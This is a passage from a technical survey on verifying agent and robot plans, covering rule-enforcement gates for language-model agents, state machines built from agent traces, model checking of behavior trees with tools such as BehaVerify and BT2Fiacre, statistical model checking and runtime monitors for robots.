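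Blocking actions that break the rules helps less when the model fails for other reasons. On an airline-service benchmark, a gate raised the large model's success rate from 39 to 54 percent but made no difference to a 35-billion-parameter model, which rarely broke the rules. On another benchmark, where the agent had to judge from free text whether it was time to act, enforcing a model's judgement made the smaller model do worse than it did with only the conversation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcement works best for frequent errors that can be detected from the recorded state alone.

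### Where a fixed workflow hurts

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, compared hand-built workflows with ReAct agents that had the same tools. The workflows were ordinary Python functions, but like fixed transitions they set the order of the steps in advance. All methods used DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows four of the tasks, with accuracy and the cost of 100 examples:

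| Task | Fixed workflow | ReAct | One model call, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions (FinQA) | 75%, $0.12 | 32%, $0.95 | 62%, $0.14 |
| Medical tasks (MedAgentBench) | 87%, $0.64 | 69%, $0.65 | 0%, $0.22 |
| Working out dates | 84%, $0.28 | 93%, $0.99 | 52%, $0.10 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 63%, $0.21 | 72%, $0.54 | 93%, $0.05 |

Kumar and colleagues found that fixed workflows were generally cheaper and more accurate than ReAct, although ReAct did better at working out dates, at more than three times the cost. On the penguin questions, a single model call did better than both agents, so splitting the task into steps made it harder. A developer should try a single call before building a state machine.

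A fixed workflow also can't handle a situation its author didn't foresee. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) criticizes earlier designs because their states can't change in response to what the agent finds. If a customer reports receiving someone else's parcel with private documents inside, none of the refund agent's five states fits. SHERPA stores its machine as data, so a program could add a state during the run, but the agent would then follow a diagram that nobody had approved. A sixth state, "hand over to an employee", would be simpler and keep the diagram fixed.

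### State machines from recorded runs

Developers can also work in the opposite direction and build a state machine from what an agent has already done. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, do this in three steps:

1. Label each message in the recorded runs with an activity, such as "search" or "edit".
2. Create a starting state and one state for each activity, and add a transition wherever one activity directly followed another.
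3. Remove transitions that occurred only once, unless they are the only way out of a state.

On twelve public datasets, this produced machines with 7 to 43 states, each in under a second. One machine, built from four models' runs on a customer-service benchmark, fitted each model's runs perfectly. This suggests that the tools and instructions influence the order of activities more than the choice of model does.

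The researchers then used the machines to predict which runs would fail. They got more useful signals from how often each state occurred, the errors in it, and how unusual each transition was than from whether a run fitted the machine, since nearly all runs did. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run receives a higher risk score than a successful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best result was 0.94, for telecom customer service. The result for SWE-agent, which fixes software bugs, was 0.80.

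Predicting failure early enough to stop a run is harder. A simple monitor for SWE-agent raised an alarm after 32 percent of a run on average. It caught 95.5 percent of the failures, and 85.9 percent of its alarms were correct. But 84.3 percent of all runs failed, so stopping every run would have been right almost as often. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.904, compared with 0.914 for stopping every run. Ranking the runs by risk a quarter of the way through gave an AUROC of 0.66, which is better than guessing but weak grounds for stopping a run.

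Recorded runs can also show how agents differ. *Taxi* (2026) draws state machines for four agents that examine flagged code for vulnerabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro often followed one attempt at error recovery with another, and often gave its verdict right after reading the flagged code. With 29 types of behavior, knowing the current type reduced uncertainty about the next only from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits.

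An approver can't use a recovered machine the way they would use a designed one, because it contains only transitions that occurred in the recorded runs, and the agent may be able to make others. It can also contain paths that no run took. Suppose the refund agent writes to the customer after checking the policy and again after receiving approval. Cho and colleagues' method would merge both points into one state, "write to customer", with transitions to "ask for approval" and "pay". The diagram would show a path from "check policy" to "pay" without approval, even if the agent had asked for approval every time. An auditor would have to search the recorded runs to find out whether it had.

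## Checking a plan with a model checker before it runs

A model checker explores every run that a plan allows, so it can find errors that have never occurred in a recorded run. It can check plans in the same way whether they come from a person, a planner or a language model.

### The procedure

1. Write the tree or state machine in the checker's input language, with a range for every variable.
2. Describe how the surroundings may change between ticks. If nobody knows what an action will return, the model allows success, failure and running.
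3. State the properties that the plan must have.
4. Run the checker. For each property, it either confirms that the property holds or returns a counterexample, which is a run that breaks it.
5. Read the counterexample and decide whether the plan, the model of the surroundings or the property is wrong.
6. Correct it and check all the properties again, since a repair can break one that held before.

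In BehaVerify, the first three steps go into one text file, which the tool translates for the model checker nuXmv. A five-node tree with its surroundings takes about 60 lines. Serbinowska and colleagues admit that the language is verbose.

The delivery robot's tree with the charging bit can serve as an example. Its model needs the battery band (low, middle or high), whether the robot holds a parcel, and the bit. The surroundings follow these rules:

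| Action in this tick | Battery by the next tick | Parcel by the next tick |
|---|---|---|
| recharge | one band higher | unchanged |
| fetch parcel | unchanged or one band lower | held, or still none |
| deliver | unchanged or one band lower | delivered |

The checker follows both possibilities where the table gives two. For now, every delivery in the model succeeds within one tick, which is unrealistic but keeps the first results simple.

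### Three kinds of property

An invariant is a condition that must hold in every reachable state. To check one, the model checker collects the starting state, then every state one step away, and so on until it finds no new ones. If none of these states breaks the condition, the invariant holds.

LTL, the notation used earlier for synthesis, describes whole runs with operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually"). A plan satisfies an LTL property only if every possible run satisfies it.

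Computation tree logic (CTL) also describes the different ways a run can continue from each point. It puts A ("on every continuation") or E ("on some continuation") before G or F. The formula AG EF delivery, which LTL cannot express, means that from every reachable state, at least one continuation leads to a delivery.

| Requirement | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The robot recharges whenever its battery is low | invariant: battery low → recharge | holds |
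| The robot delivers only when it holds a parcel | invariant: deliver → holding parcel | holds |
| Low battery leads to recharging | G(battery low → F recharge) | holds |
| A delivery always remains possible | AG EF delivery | holds |
| Every parcel is eventually delivered | G F delivery | fails |

The first row is stricter than the third, though they look similar. A robot that finished its current delivery before driving to the charger would break the invariant but could still satisfy the LTL property. The operator has to specify which one they mean.

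For the last row, we assume that parcels leave the depot in the order they arrived, so each one is eventually delivered as long as deliveries never stop permanently.

Serbinowska and colleagues illustrate the difference between the last two rows with a drone that picks a direction at random on each tick. The property that the drone always eventually reaches its goal is false, because it could fly north and south forever, but the property that it can always still reach the goal is true, because the right sequence of moves remains possible.

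These properties also catch some mistakes that static validation misses in trees written by language models. If the tree has the charging branch to the right of the parcel branch, the first invariant fails, and the counterexample shows a robot setting off with a low battery. If the tree leaves out the step of fetching a parcel, the second invariant fails. A tree that sends the parcel to the wrong room gets the same five results as the correct tree, because none of the properties mentions a room.

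An author who doesn't know where to start can ask whether each node can finish, succeed, fail or be halted. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (Ingrand, 2025) presents BT2Fiacre, a tool that generates these questions automatically. A leaf that can never run usually points to a mistake in the tree.

### Why deliveries can stop

In the counterexample to "every parcel is eventually delivered," the robot has no parcel, tries to fetch one, fails, and tries again forever. A counterexample to a liveness property typically ends in such a loop, because a run that stops early might have reached its goal if it had continued.

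No change to the tree can deliver parcels that the robot is unable to pick up. The author can instead add an assumption:

(G F fetch → G F pick-up) → G F delivery

In words, if the robot's repeated attempts to fetch a parcel don't fail forever, then deliveries never stop. This property holds because a robot with a parcel either delivers it at once or charges for at most two ticks and then delivers it. A robot without one keeps returning to "fetch parcel", and by assumption one of its attempts succeeds.

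The proof still relies on deliveries that take a single tick. If the model lets them take longer, the checker finds another loop. The table shows the values at the moment when the tree chooses an action:

| Tick | Battery | Charging bit | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | off | deliver | not there yet, battery falls |
| 2 | middle | off | deliver | not there yet, battery falls |
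| 3 | low | on | recharge | battery rises |
| 4 | middle | on | recharge | battery rises |
| 5 | high | off | deliver | as in tick 1 |

The robot holds the parcel throughout, so the assumption about fetching doesn't help. The loop may reflect a real fault, because the recipient may live farther away than one battery charge allows. Assuming that repeated deliveries eventually succeed would rule out the loop, but that is safe only if somebody has checked the assumption. It would be better to measure the longest trip and have the robot refuse parcels for rooms it can't reach.

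### Properties that are true for the wrong reason

A property can also hold because the author wrote it incorrectly. For example, G(p → F q) means that every p leads to a later q, but (G p) → F q means only that if p is always true, q happens at some point. The second formula is therefore true of any run in which p is false even once.

Some of Ingrand's printed formulas for a drone seem to have this problem. One is meant to require the drone to try to land whenever a measurement shows the battery is critical. As printed, the "always" covers only the condition, so under the usual rules of precedence the formula has the weaker meaning. The checker verified this formula in a thousandth of a second, whereas checking a limit on the same drone's height took 242 seconds.

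Ingrand also used a different notation to check a stricter version, which requires the landing to begin within two time units if each node takes one. The check took 49 seconds and found it true, so the claim about landing is sound. Another formula, that the mission fails if the camera search fails, has no stricter version. It would probably be false with the brackets in the intended place, because the model allows a flight action to run forever, and the mission would then never end.

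The author can test the formula by breaking the plan on purpose. If the author deletes the landing action and the checker still reports that a critical battery leads to a landing, the formula is wrong. The author can also use the checker to test whether the condition p ever occurs.

### Compressing a tick into one step

A straightforward model of a behavior tree visits one node per step, as the translation to a finite-state machine does. When the delivery robot is on its way with a parcel, one tick takes 17 node visits plus one update of the surroundings, or 18 steps. Most of these steps only pass a value up or down the tree.

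BehaVerify replaces these steps with a single one, a method its developers call fastforwarding. It works out in advance how the values at the end of a tick depend on those at the start. For the delivery robot, with bit₀ as the charging bit at the start of the tick and bit₁ as its value after the first leaf, the formulas are:

- bit₁ = on if the battery is low, off if it is high, and bit₀ otherwise
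- action = recharge if bit₁ is on, deliver if bit₁ is off and the robot holds a parcel, and fetch otherwise

The checker stores only the battery, the parcel and bit₀. It calculates bit₁ and the action when it needs them, so they add no states. Compilers and other verification tools have long used the same idea of giving a variable a new name each time its value may change.

Properties can still refer to moments within a tick. BehaVerify calls the successive values of a variable its stages and numbers them from zero. The earlier statement "the bit is on whenever the battery is low" is false at stage 0 and true at stage 1, so whoever writes the property has to name the stage.

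Serbinowska and colleagues argue that fastforwarding isn't a modeling shortcut, which would usually need a proof that it doesn't change the results. Their formal definition already describes a tree's behavior from one tick to the next, and fastforwarding builds exactly those transitions. If a leaf can choose between two values, the single step splits into two. Each step in the definition therefore matches one in the model, and vice versa. This relation, called bisimulation, guarantees that both have the same LTL and CTL properties.

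This argument assumes that each node runs at most once per tick, that nodes return immediately, and that the surroundings change only between ticks. A retry decorator that loops within a tick breaks the first assumption, and a leaf that waits for a slow camera breaks the second. The third is never quite true, but at 100 ticks a second a robot acts on an outdated battery reading for only about a hundredth of a second.

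To measure the gain, Serbinowska and colleagues ran BehaVerify with both encodings on the same series of trees. They used a six-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and stopped each check after five minutes. The table gives times in seconds:

| Nodes | CTL, one step per tick | CTL, node by node | LTL, one step per tick | LTL, node by node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 0.06 | 4.62 | 1.31 | 35.49 |
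| 263 | 0.11 | 53.03 | 4.27 | over 300 |
| 519 | 0.24 | over 300 | 13.62 | over 300 |
| 2,055 | 2.24 | over 300 | 153.65 | over 300 |

The node-by-node and compressed encodings gave the same answer whenever the node-by-node check finished. With 263 nodes, the node-by-node model had about 2²²⁶ combinations of values and the compressed one had about 2¹⁰.

On the largest tree, the LTL property took almost 70 times as long to check as the CTL property, probably in part because nuXmv turns an LTL formula into an additional machine and searches the two together. An author who can state a requirement as an invariant or in CTL may therefore get an answer much sooner.

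Like the 20,000-node tree mentioned earlier, the test trees are large but have few states. The 2,055-node tree has at most 8,200 states in the compressed model. A smaller tree with more variables can take much longer to check, as the next case shows.

### A drone that failed to land

Ingrand's drone searches an area with a camera. Its tree has 38 nodes, and one branch deals with the battery, which can be good, low or critical. If it is low, the drone should fly to a charging station. If it is critical, the drone should land at once. Slightly simplified, the branch looks like this:

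```
Sequence (with memory)
├── Fallback (with memory)
│   ├── measure battery             (always returns failure)
│   ├── battery not critical?       (condition)
│   └── land                        (never returns success)
├── battery not critical?           (condition)
└── Fallback (with memory)
    ├── battery good?               (condition)
    └── fly to charging station     (action)
```

"Measure battery" returns failure so that the fallback goes on to test the result. If the battery is critical, the test fails and the drone lands.

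Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt the tree in BehaVerify and added a property: whenever the main part of the tree is active and the battery is critical, the landing action must be active too. nuXmv returned a counterexample, which works like this:

| Tick | Battery | What the sequence does | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | passes the test for a critical battery and reaches its third child | sets off for the charging station |
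| 2 | critical | resumes its third child and skips the test | keeps flying |

The flight to the charging station takes many ticks, and on each one the sequence still has the battery marked as handled. The tree therefore doesn't respond when the charge drops from low to critical. If the station is too far away, the drone crashes even though the tree runs exactly as written.

This flaw is hard to see in the diagram because the test for a critical battery is in the right place, to the left of everything else. It is much easier to see in the counterexample, where BehaVerify draws one picture of the tree per tick and colors each node by the value it returned. In the second picture, the nodes for measuring and landing have returned nothing.

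Ingrand had checked that a critical battery leads to a landing, but the property applied only when the measuring node had just finished. The faulty tree satisfies this property because the drone lands every time it measures a critical battery, but the drone stops measuring. In Ingrand's model, the battery value also seems to change only when the tree measures it, so the model may not have contained a run in which the battery became critical unnoticed. According to Serbinowska and colleagues, BT2Fiacre could express their property and should in principle find the flaw, given enough time and memory. They say they found it because their specifications were easy to write and their checks ran fast, which made it practical to test more properties.

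A tree without memory nodes avoids the problem. It tests the battery on every tick, and a critical reading interrupts the flight to the charging station. Serbinowska and colleagues rewrote the original tree to reduce the number of states, and their new version works this way. Confirming that the drone stays within its height limits took 86.87 seconds for the original tree and 0.48 seconds for the new one.

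The height check on the original tree took far longer than the CTL check on the largest test tree, even though the largest test tree has fifty times as many nodes. The drone's position has 61 possible values for each of its two horizontal coordinates and 81 for its height.

### What the tools can express

Several research groups have built checkers for behavior trees. MoVe4BT has a graphical interface and translates trees into a notation for timed, concurrent processes. BT2Fiacre produces a network of small timed machines, one per node. BT2BIP also turns every node into a state machine and every link between nodes into a rule for how the machines interact. *Formal modeling and verification of behavior trees using BIP framework* (Wang, Bliudze and colleagues, 2024) proves this translation correct and reports that it revealed design flaws in the paper's case studies.

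Serbinowska and colleagues compared these three with their own tool:

| | BehaVerify | MoVe4BT | BT2Fiacre | BT2BIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CTL | yes | no | yes | no |
| Invariants | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Variables in properties | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Children that truly run in parallel | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Time limits in properties | only with a tick counter | yes | yes | no |
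| Code that runs the checked tree | yes | no | yes | no |

For a plan with deadlines, such as landing within two seconds, BT2Fiacre or MoVe4BT may be a better choice than BehaVerify. A tick counter on the blackboard can replace a built-in clock, but it multiplies the number of states. For the delivery robot, which has no deadlines and one action at a time, BehaVerify covers every property in the earlier table.

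Two other translators, ArcadeBT and BTCompiler, use different methods. ArcadeBT turns a tree into constrained Horn clauses, which are logical rules of the form "if this state is reachable and this condition holds, then that state is reachable too". These rules suit safety properties, which require that the tree never reach a bad state. BTCompiler uses Rocq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and the programming language OCaml. *Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B* (2022) instead describes the behavior tree format itself in Event-B, a mathematical notation for software, so that users can prove invariants of particular trees.

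The speed comparisons come from BehaVerify's developers. They report that their tool was about 100 times faster than MoVe4BT on trees of 50 to 20,000 nodes. BT2Fiacre didn't finish the drone's height check within five minutes for either version of the tree. BT2BIP timed out when checking LTL properties of larger trees, although BehaVerify's developers couldn't get its released version to run for their reproducibility package.

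They did use examples that the other groups had published, which should favor the other tools. But no two tools accept the same input or give every node the same meaning, so a rebuilt tree is only the closest equivalent of the original. The five-minute limit also matters, because BT2Fiacre listed all 49 million states of the original drone model when Ingrand let it run for 76 minutes on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory. An hour's wait is acceptable for a plan that a robot will follow for years, but it discourages the plan's author from checking after every small edit.

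The tools' agreement is more reassuring than their speed. BT2BIP, BT2Fiacre and BehaVerify all checked a behavior tree for a Mars rover that unfolds its solar panels to charge and should fold them in a storm. All three found that the tree breaks this storm rule, in BehaVerify's version because low power takes precedence over hibernating. The three also gave matching results on a train controller.

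Ingrand's largest example is the default navigation tree of Nav2. Listing its 172 million states took more than an hour and a half. The automatic questions about each node revealed nothing unexpected. Ingrand also checked Nav2's special control nodes in small separate trees. The checker confirmed, for example, that a Recovery node fails when its recovery action fails.

Ingrand notes that it is hard to predict how many states a given tree will have. If a check doesn't finish even with small ranges and no memory nodes, the tree's designer can check parts of the tree separately, but this can miss faults that arise only when the parts share a variable.

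### The same tree in two libraries

A proof applies to the nodes as the checker defines them. If the robot's software defines them differently, the robot may do something that the checker has ruled out. The conflicting names that the textbook and BehaviorTree.CPP use for sequences are one of several examples.

The table shows where different kinds of sequence resume on the next tick:

| Kind of sequence | After a child returned running | After a child failed |
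|---|---|---|
| PyTrees Sequence without memory, BehaviorTree.CPP ReactiveSequence | first child | first child |
| PyTrees Sequence with memory, BehaviorTree.CPP Sequence | running child | first child |
| BehaviorTree.CPP SequenceWithMemory | running child | failed child |

Suppose the delivery robot's parcel branch fails because the recipient's door is locked, and somebody takes the parcel out of the robot's gripper. On the next attempt, the first two kinds of sequence check for a parcel again. SequenceWithMemory resumes at "deliver", so the robot drives to the door without a parcel. The property "the robot delivers only when it holds a parcel" is therefore true in one library's tree and false in another's, although the diagrams look the same. Serbinowska and colleagues note that PyTrees has no counterpart to SequenceWithMemory.

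The library version can also matter. In py_trees 2.1, a Sequence has memory by default. In py_trees 2.4, the author has to specify whether it has memory, so a tree that relied on the old default needs an extra argument to work as before.

Nav2's *PersistentSequence* stores its position on the blackboard and keeps it even when a higher branch halts the sequence, which is useful for resuming a mission after a pause. Every other sequence in the table would start again from its first child after such an interruption.

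Parallel nodes also differ. Ghiorzi and colleagues show that the textbook's version ticks all its children every time, while BehaviorTree.CPP's version skips those that have finished. Suppose a parallel node combines the condition "path clear?" with the action "drive", and both must succeed. The robot checks the path on every tick in the textbook's version, but in BehaviorTree.CPP's it stops checking once the condition has succeeded, even if a person then steps in front of it.

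Whoever writes a behavior tree also has to decide whether the software should wait for or halt any children still running when a parallel node succeeds or fails. Ingrand points out in *Documentation for BT2Fiacre* that the format leaves this open, and BT2Fiacre requires the writer to choose.

The model and the robot can also differ within a single tick. When an earlier child of a reactive node starts running, the tree ticks it before halting the later child. Ghiorzi and colleagues warn that both actions can therefore briefly run together. In the delivery robot, "recharge" might command the wheels to turn around while "deliver" is still driving forward. In a model that treats the tick as one step, only "recharge" runs. The motor controller should accept commands from just one skill at a time, whatever the checker has proved about the tree.

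The most direct way to avoid such mismatches is to generate the robot's program from the checked model. BehaVerify writes PyTrees code and a Haskell version that its developers use to test the other outputs. With BT2Fiacre, an engine can run the checked model itself in place of a behavior-tree library. Either translator could still contain errors, as Ingrand acknowledges about BT2Fiacre. A team that has to keep its existing library can at least run the same inputs through the model and the robot's software and compare which leaves become active.

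### Use outside research groups

There is little public evidence that companies check their behavior trees this way. BehaVerify's developers have run checked trees on underwater vehicles and quadcopters, but these were their own projects. Ingrand's laboratory in Toulouse, not a company that deploys Nav2, checked the Nav2 tree. The paper by Ghiorzi and colleagues has six authors, three of whom list Bosch as their employer. This suggests industrial interest in precise definitions but doesn't show that Bosch uses them to check the trees in its products.

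Some of the obstacles are practical. BehaVerify was not available as an ordinary installable package until its 2026 release. It can't yet produce code for BehaviorTree.CPP, the library Nav2 uses, so a team using that library would have to rewrite its tree in BehaVerify's language and keep the two versions consistent. BT2Fiacre follows BehaviorTree.CPP's rules but reads trees in its own format, not the library's XML.

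A small team can still get much of the benefit by modelling only the part of its plan where a mistake would be dangerous. In the drone's tree, that part is the battery branch, which has about ten nodes and one variable with three values. Without the coordinates, a checker would probably find the missed landing in well under a second.

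## Modelling the surroundings and monitoring the running plan

A delivery robot can still run out of battery in a corridor after a model checker has proved that it recharges whenever its battery is low, because the proof applies to a model in which the charger always works, the battery reading is always right, a tick takes no time and nobody gets in the way.

### Four gaps between the model and the robot

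| Part | What the model assumes | How the battery can run out anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | the battery rises while "recharge" is running | the charging contacts are dirty, and the leaf keeps returning running |
| Sensors | the reading matches the charge | a worn battery reports 30 percent when it holds 10 |
| Timing | every leaf returns at once | "deliver" waits minutes for a map before it returns, and the tree can't test the battery meanwhile |
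| Surroundings | the robot can reach the charger | somebody has parked a trolley in front of it |

The invariant "battery low → recharge" stays true even with the dirty contacts or the trolley, because it only covers which action the tree selects, and the tree selects the right one on every tick. To check the outcome too, an author can add a fourth battery band, "empty", and require that the robot never reaches it. If the model also lets "recharge" run without raising the battery level, this property fails, and the author has to decide what the robot should do when charging doesn't work.

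Ingrand points out that the real world is often more constrained than a model that lets an action return any value, so some counterexamples may describe runs that can't happen. Restricting the model removes these false alarms, but every restriction is an assumption that somebody has to test on the robot.

The author can model the sensor with two variables, one for the actual charge and one for the reading. If the reading can be up to 5 points too high, the sensor may show 24 when the robot has 19 percent left, so the tree has to treat any reading below 25 as low. The extra variable raises the number of combinations for the robot from 12 to at most 36.

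Sensor data can also be out of date by the time the robot uses it. Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, studied this with five robots that cross a 50 × 50 grid on intersecting paths. (Timed Rebeca is a modelling language for programs that exchange messages.) Each robot scans for obstacles at fixed intervals and uses the latest scan to decide how to move. They require each robot to take more than two scan intervals to cross a grid cell, by analogy with the sampling theorem from signal processing. With cells 25.5 centimetres wide and a scan every 0.1 seconds, robots must move slower than 0.255 / 0.2 = 1.275 metres per second.

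The cells also have to be small compared with the robot. The model moves a robot one cell at a time, so if a cell is longer than the robot, two robots can pass through each other between steps without a recorded collision. The researchers require the cell width to be less than the robot's length divided by √2, or about 28 centimetres for their 40-centimetre robots.

They then compared the model checker's verdicts with simulated runs of the ROS 2 program:

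| Robot speeds (metres per second) | Scan interval | Model checker | Failed simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| three settings with mixed speeds, 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.10 s | no collision | 0 of 15 |
| all 0.5, with equal waiting times | 0.10 s | collision possible | 2 of 5 |
| all 0.9 | 0.14 s | collision possible | 3 of 5 |
| mixed, 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.14 s | collision possible | 5 of 5 |

The robots at 0.5 metres per second collided even though they were far below the speed limit, so obeying the limit is not enough to prevent collisions. Robots with equal speeds and waiting times tend to reach a crossing together. Testing could easily have missed this fault, because if two runs in five fail, three test runs in a row will all succeed about 22 percent of the time.

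The agreement between model and program is encouraging, but it is partly the result of tuning, because Trinh and colleagues made the model finer when a simulation showed a collision it had missed. They kept the two consistent by hand and ran no physical robots. Ten robots produced 434,615 states, and more robots or longer paths used up the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory.

### A neural network inside a leaf

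A leaf that contains a neural network is hard to model, because nobody can read the network's rule from its code. If the network has few possible inputs, a program can run it on all of them and record the outputs in a table. BehaVerify does this, and Serbinowska and colleagues tested it on a drone that flies to random goals on a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles.

The network replaces the drone's path-finding algorithm. It takes the coordinates of the drone and its goal, four whole numbers in total, and outputs one of four directions or "don't move". Each number has ten possible values, so there are 10⁴ = 10,000 possible inputs. BehaVerify writes the network's output for each input into the model, so the model checker doesn't have to analyze the network's 1,000 hidden neurons, and the results are exact for that network.

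The researchers trained two such networks. One gave the right answer for all of its training data, the other for 99.95 percent of it.

| Property | Network with accuracy 1.0 | Network with accuracy 0.9995 |
|---|---|---|
| The drone never enters an obstacle | holds (0.87 s) | holds (0.95 s) |
| The drone always eventually reaches its goal, unless the goal is an obstacle | holds (9.24 s) | fails (33.15 s) |

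In the counterexample, the less accurate network kept choosing an action that made no progress, and the drone stopped permanently. One wrong output is enough to cause this. If the network outputs "don't move", the drone's position and goal don't change before the next tick, so the network receives the same input and produces the same output again. If the training data contained each input once, an accuracy of 0.9995 means at most about five wrong outputs.

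A test of the network alone could easily miss the fault, because standing still is a safe answer for any single input and becomes a failure only when the tree calls the network repeatedly and gets the same answer. The delivery robot could fail the same way if a network planned its route to the charger. It would stand in the corridor with "recharge" running until the battery was empty. Switching to an ordinary path-finding program after a set number of ticks without movement would end the stall.

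The table grows with the number of possible inputs, not with the size of the network. A network that decides from the charge in whole percent, the destination and whether the robot holds a parcel has only 101 × 20 × 2 = 4,040 possible inputs. For the drone, a 100 × 100 grid would need 100 million rows, and a table for a network that reads camera images would be too large to build. BehaVerify can also write the network's layers into the model as formulas, but the published experiments use only tables.

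### Estimating a probability from sampled runs

Exhaustive checking, as in the previous section, covers every possible event, however unlikely. Statistical model checking gives each event a probability, simulates many runs and counts how many satisfy the property.

Suppose another robot occupies the charger on one attempt in five, independently each time, and the delivery robot calls for help after three failed attempts. An exhaustive checker reports that the property "the robot never has to call for help" is false and shows a run with three failures. The probability of three failures in a row is 0.2³ = 0.008, so a statistical checker reports that the property holds on about 99.2 percent of visits to the charger. An operator needs that percentage to decide whether to buy a second charger.

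The user chooses a maximum error ε and a confidence 1 − δ, and these determine how many runs the checker needs. By a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, it is enough to simulate

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. An error of 0.01 with 95 percent confidence requires about 18,400 runs, and half the error requires four times as many. Some tools use tighter methods and stop earlier. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, which is why the method suits systems that are too large to explore completely.

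*AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) applies it to whole ROS 2 systems. The open-source tool, developed at Bosch Research and the French research organization CEA, reads behavior trees directly from BehaviorTree.CPP's XML. The user describes the leaves, the other ROS 2 programs and the surroundings as state machines that exchange events. AS2FM translates everything into a network of Markov decision processes, a standard model for systems with both choices and chance. Another program, SMC Storm, then simulates runs of this network.

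The case study is an assembly robot that moves a block and may drop it. The model consists of 14 state machines. The property requires the move to succeed or the robot to start its recovery within a time limit after the move is aborted. SMC Storm estimated a 0.499 probability that the property holds, with a maximum error of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence.

The cause was clear from the simulated runs. The tree used BehaviorTree.CPP's plain Sequence, which has memory, so it checked for a fallen block only before the move began. If the block fell later, the recovery never started. When the researchers replaced the node with a ReactiveSequence, the estimate rose to 1. The check took less than a second. The same confusion of names would let the delivery robot keep driving with a low battery.

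The figure of 0.499 mostly reflects the researchers' assumption that the block falls half the time. If the gripper dropped only one block in a thousand, the same faulty tree would satisfy the property in 99.9 percent of runs, and an estimate with an error of 0.01 could not distinguish it from a correct tree. Making failures much more frequent in the model than in reality therefore helps expose design faults. Realistic rates are useful for estimating how often the finished robot will fail.

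Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can miss rare cases. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs has an 83 percent chance of not appearing in 18,400 runs. A fleet that charges a thousand times a day would have this failure about once every hundred days.

| | Exhaustive checking | Statistical checking |
|---|---|---|
| The author supplies | the possible events | the possible events and their probabilities |
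| Answer | holds, or a run that breaks the property | an estimated probability with a stated error |
| Rare failures | always found, if the model contains them | often missed |
| Main limit | number of reachable states | number and length of the runs |
| "Eventually" without a deadline | can be proved | needs a time limit, since every simulated run has to stop |

In a test with a robot on a square grid, BehaVerify was faster than AS2FM and SMC Storm up to a size of 110 × 110. On larger grids it was slower, because its running time grew exponentially while that of the statistical method grew linearly. However, BehaVerify produces a proof, while the statistical method produces an estimate. The delivery robot's tree has only a dozen combinations, so there is no reason to settle for an estimate. An estimate may be all that is feasible once the model includes timers, messages between programs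 and a crowded building.

### Building a runtime monitor

A runtime monitor is a program that reads the robot's data during a run and reports when that run breaks a property. It needs no model of the surroundings or list of reachable states, but it can't show whether the property would hold in runs that haven't happened.

Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors*, build monitors from LTL formulas:

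1. The user writes the property and marks where in the tree to use the monitor.
2. A program called LTL2BA turns the formula into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that accepts exactly those infinite runs that satisfy the formula.
3. The automaton may offer several transitions for the same input, so the monitor stores the set of all states it could be in. At each step, it uses the latest values to compute the next set.
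4. If the set is empty, no continuation can satisfy the property, and the verdict is "false". If the set contains an accepting state that the automaton can never be forced to leave, the verdict is "true". Otherwise it is "unknown".

For the delivery robot, a useful property is G(battery low → X not delivering), where X means "on the next tick", so the robot has one tick to react. The automaton has two states, "free" and "warned". A low battery leads to "warned", which has no transition for a robot that is delivering.

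| Tick | Battery | Action | Possible states afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | middle | deliver | free | unknown |
| 2 | low | deliver | warned | unknown |
| 3 | low | deliver | none | false |

Even if a robot behaves perfectly for years, the monitor never gives the verdict "true" for this property, because the robot could still violate it on the next tick.

A monitor can never reach a verdict on some properties. For example, no finite run can violate "a low battery is always followed by recharging at some point", since the robot might still recharge later. Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues (2021) solve this in *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification* by adding a deadline. Their monitor starts a countdown when it reads a low battery level, lowers the count by one on each tick, and raises an alarm if the count reaches zero before the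 robot sets off for the charger.

They tested two monitors on R1, a humanoid service robot on wheels, and on a simulation of it. The robot has to go to its charger when the battery falls below 30 percent. It must never fall below 20, because the researchers assume that about 10 percent is enough to reach the charger from anywhere. They then caused three faults:

| Fault | Robot | Property that the monitor found broken |
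|---|---|---|
| They set the battery level to 10 percent by hand | simulated | never below 20 percent |
| The condition "battery above 30 percent" returned success down to 20 percent | simulated | low battery leads to the charger within the deadline |
| A person with a joypad kept driving the robot away from the charger | real | never below 20 percent |

Model checking would have missed the second fault if the model assumed that the condition leaf's result was always correct, and the third if the model left out the joypad. The monitors caught both without any information about their causes, because they read the messages passed between the robot's programs.

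However, the monitors use the same battery reading as the tree, so neither reacts if a worn battery reports 35 percent when it holds 10. Detecting that error would require a second source, such as the battery's voltage or the time since the last charge.

### When the alarm comes and what the robot does

The monitor on the real R1 raised its alarm at 19 percent battery, when the robot had already broken the rule. The alarm was still useful because the robot needs only about 10 percent to get to the charger. An alarm at 10 percent would have come too late. A monitor's limit should leave the robot enough time to respond.

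A monitor can also give an earlier warning by checking the planned action instead of its result. Serbinowska and colleagues did this with a drone in a simulated neighborhood. They had verified its controller for moves of one grid square at a time, which made the drone slow. When it moved two squares at a time, it could crash into obstacles or fly back and forth forever. They added two monitors:

| Monitor | Raises an alarm if | Prevents |
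|---|---|---|
| Collision | the planned move would end on an obstacle | crashes |
| Reversal | the planned move is the exact opposite of the previous one | endless loops |
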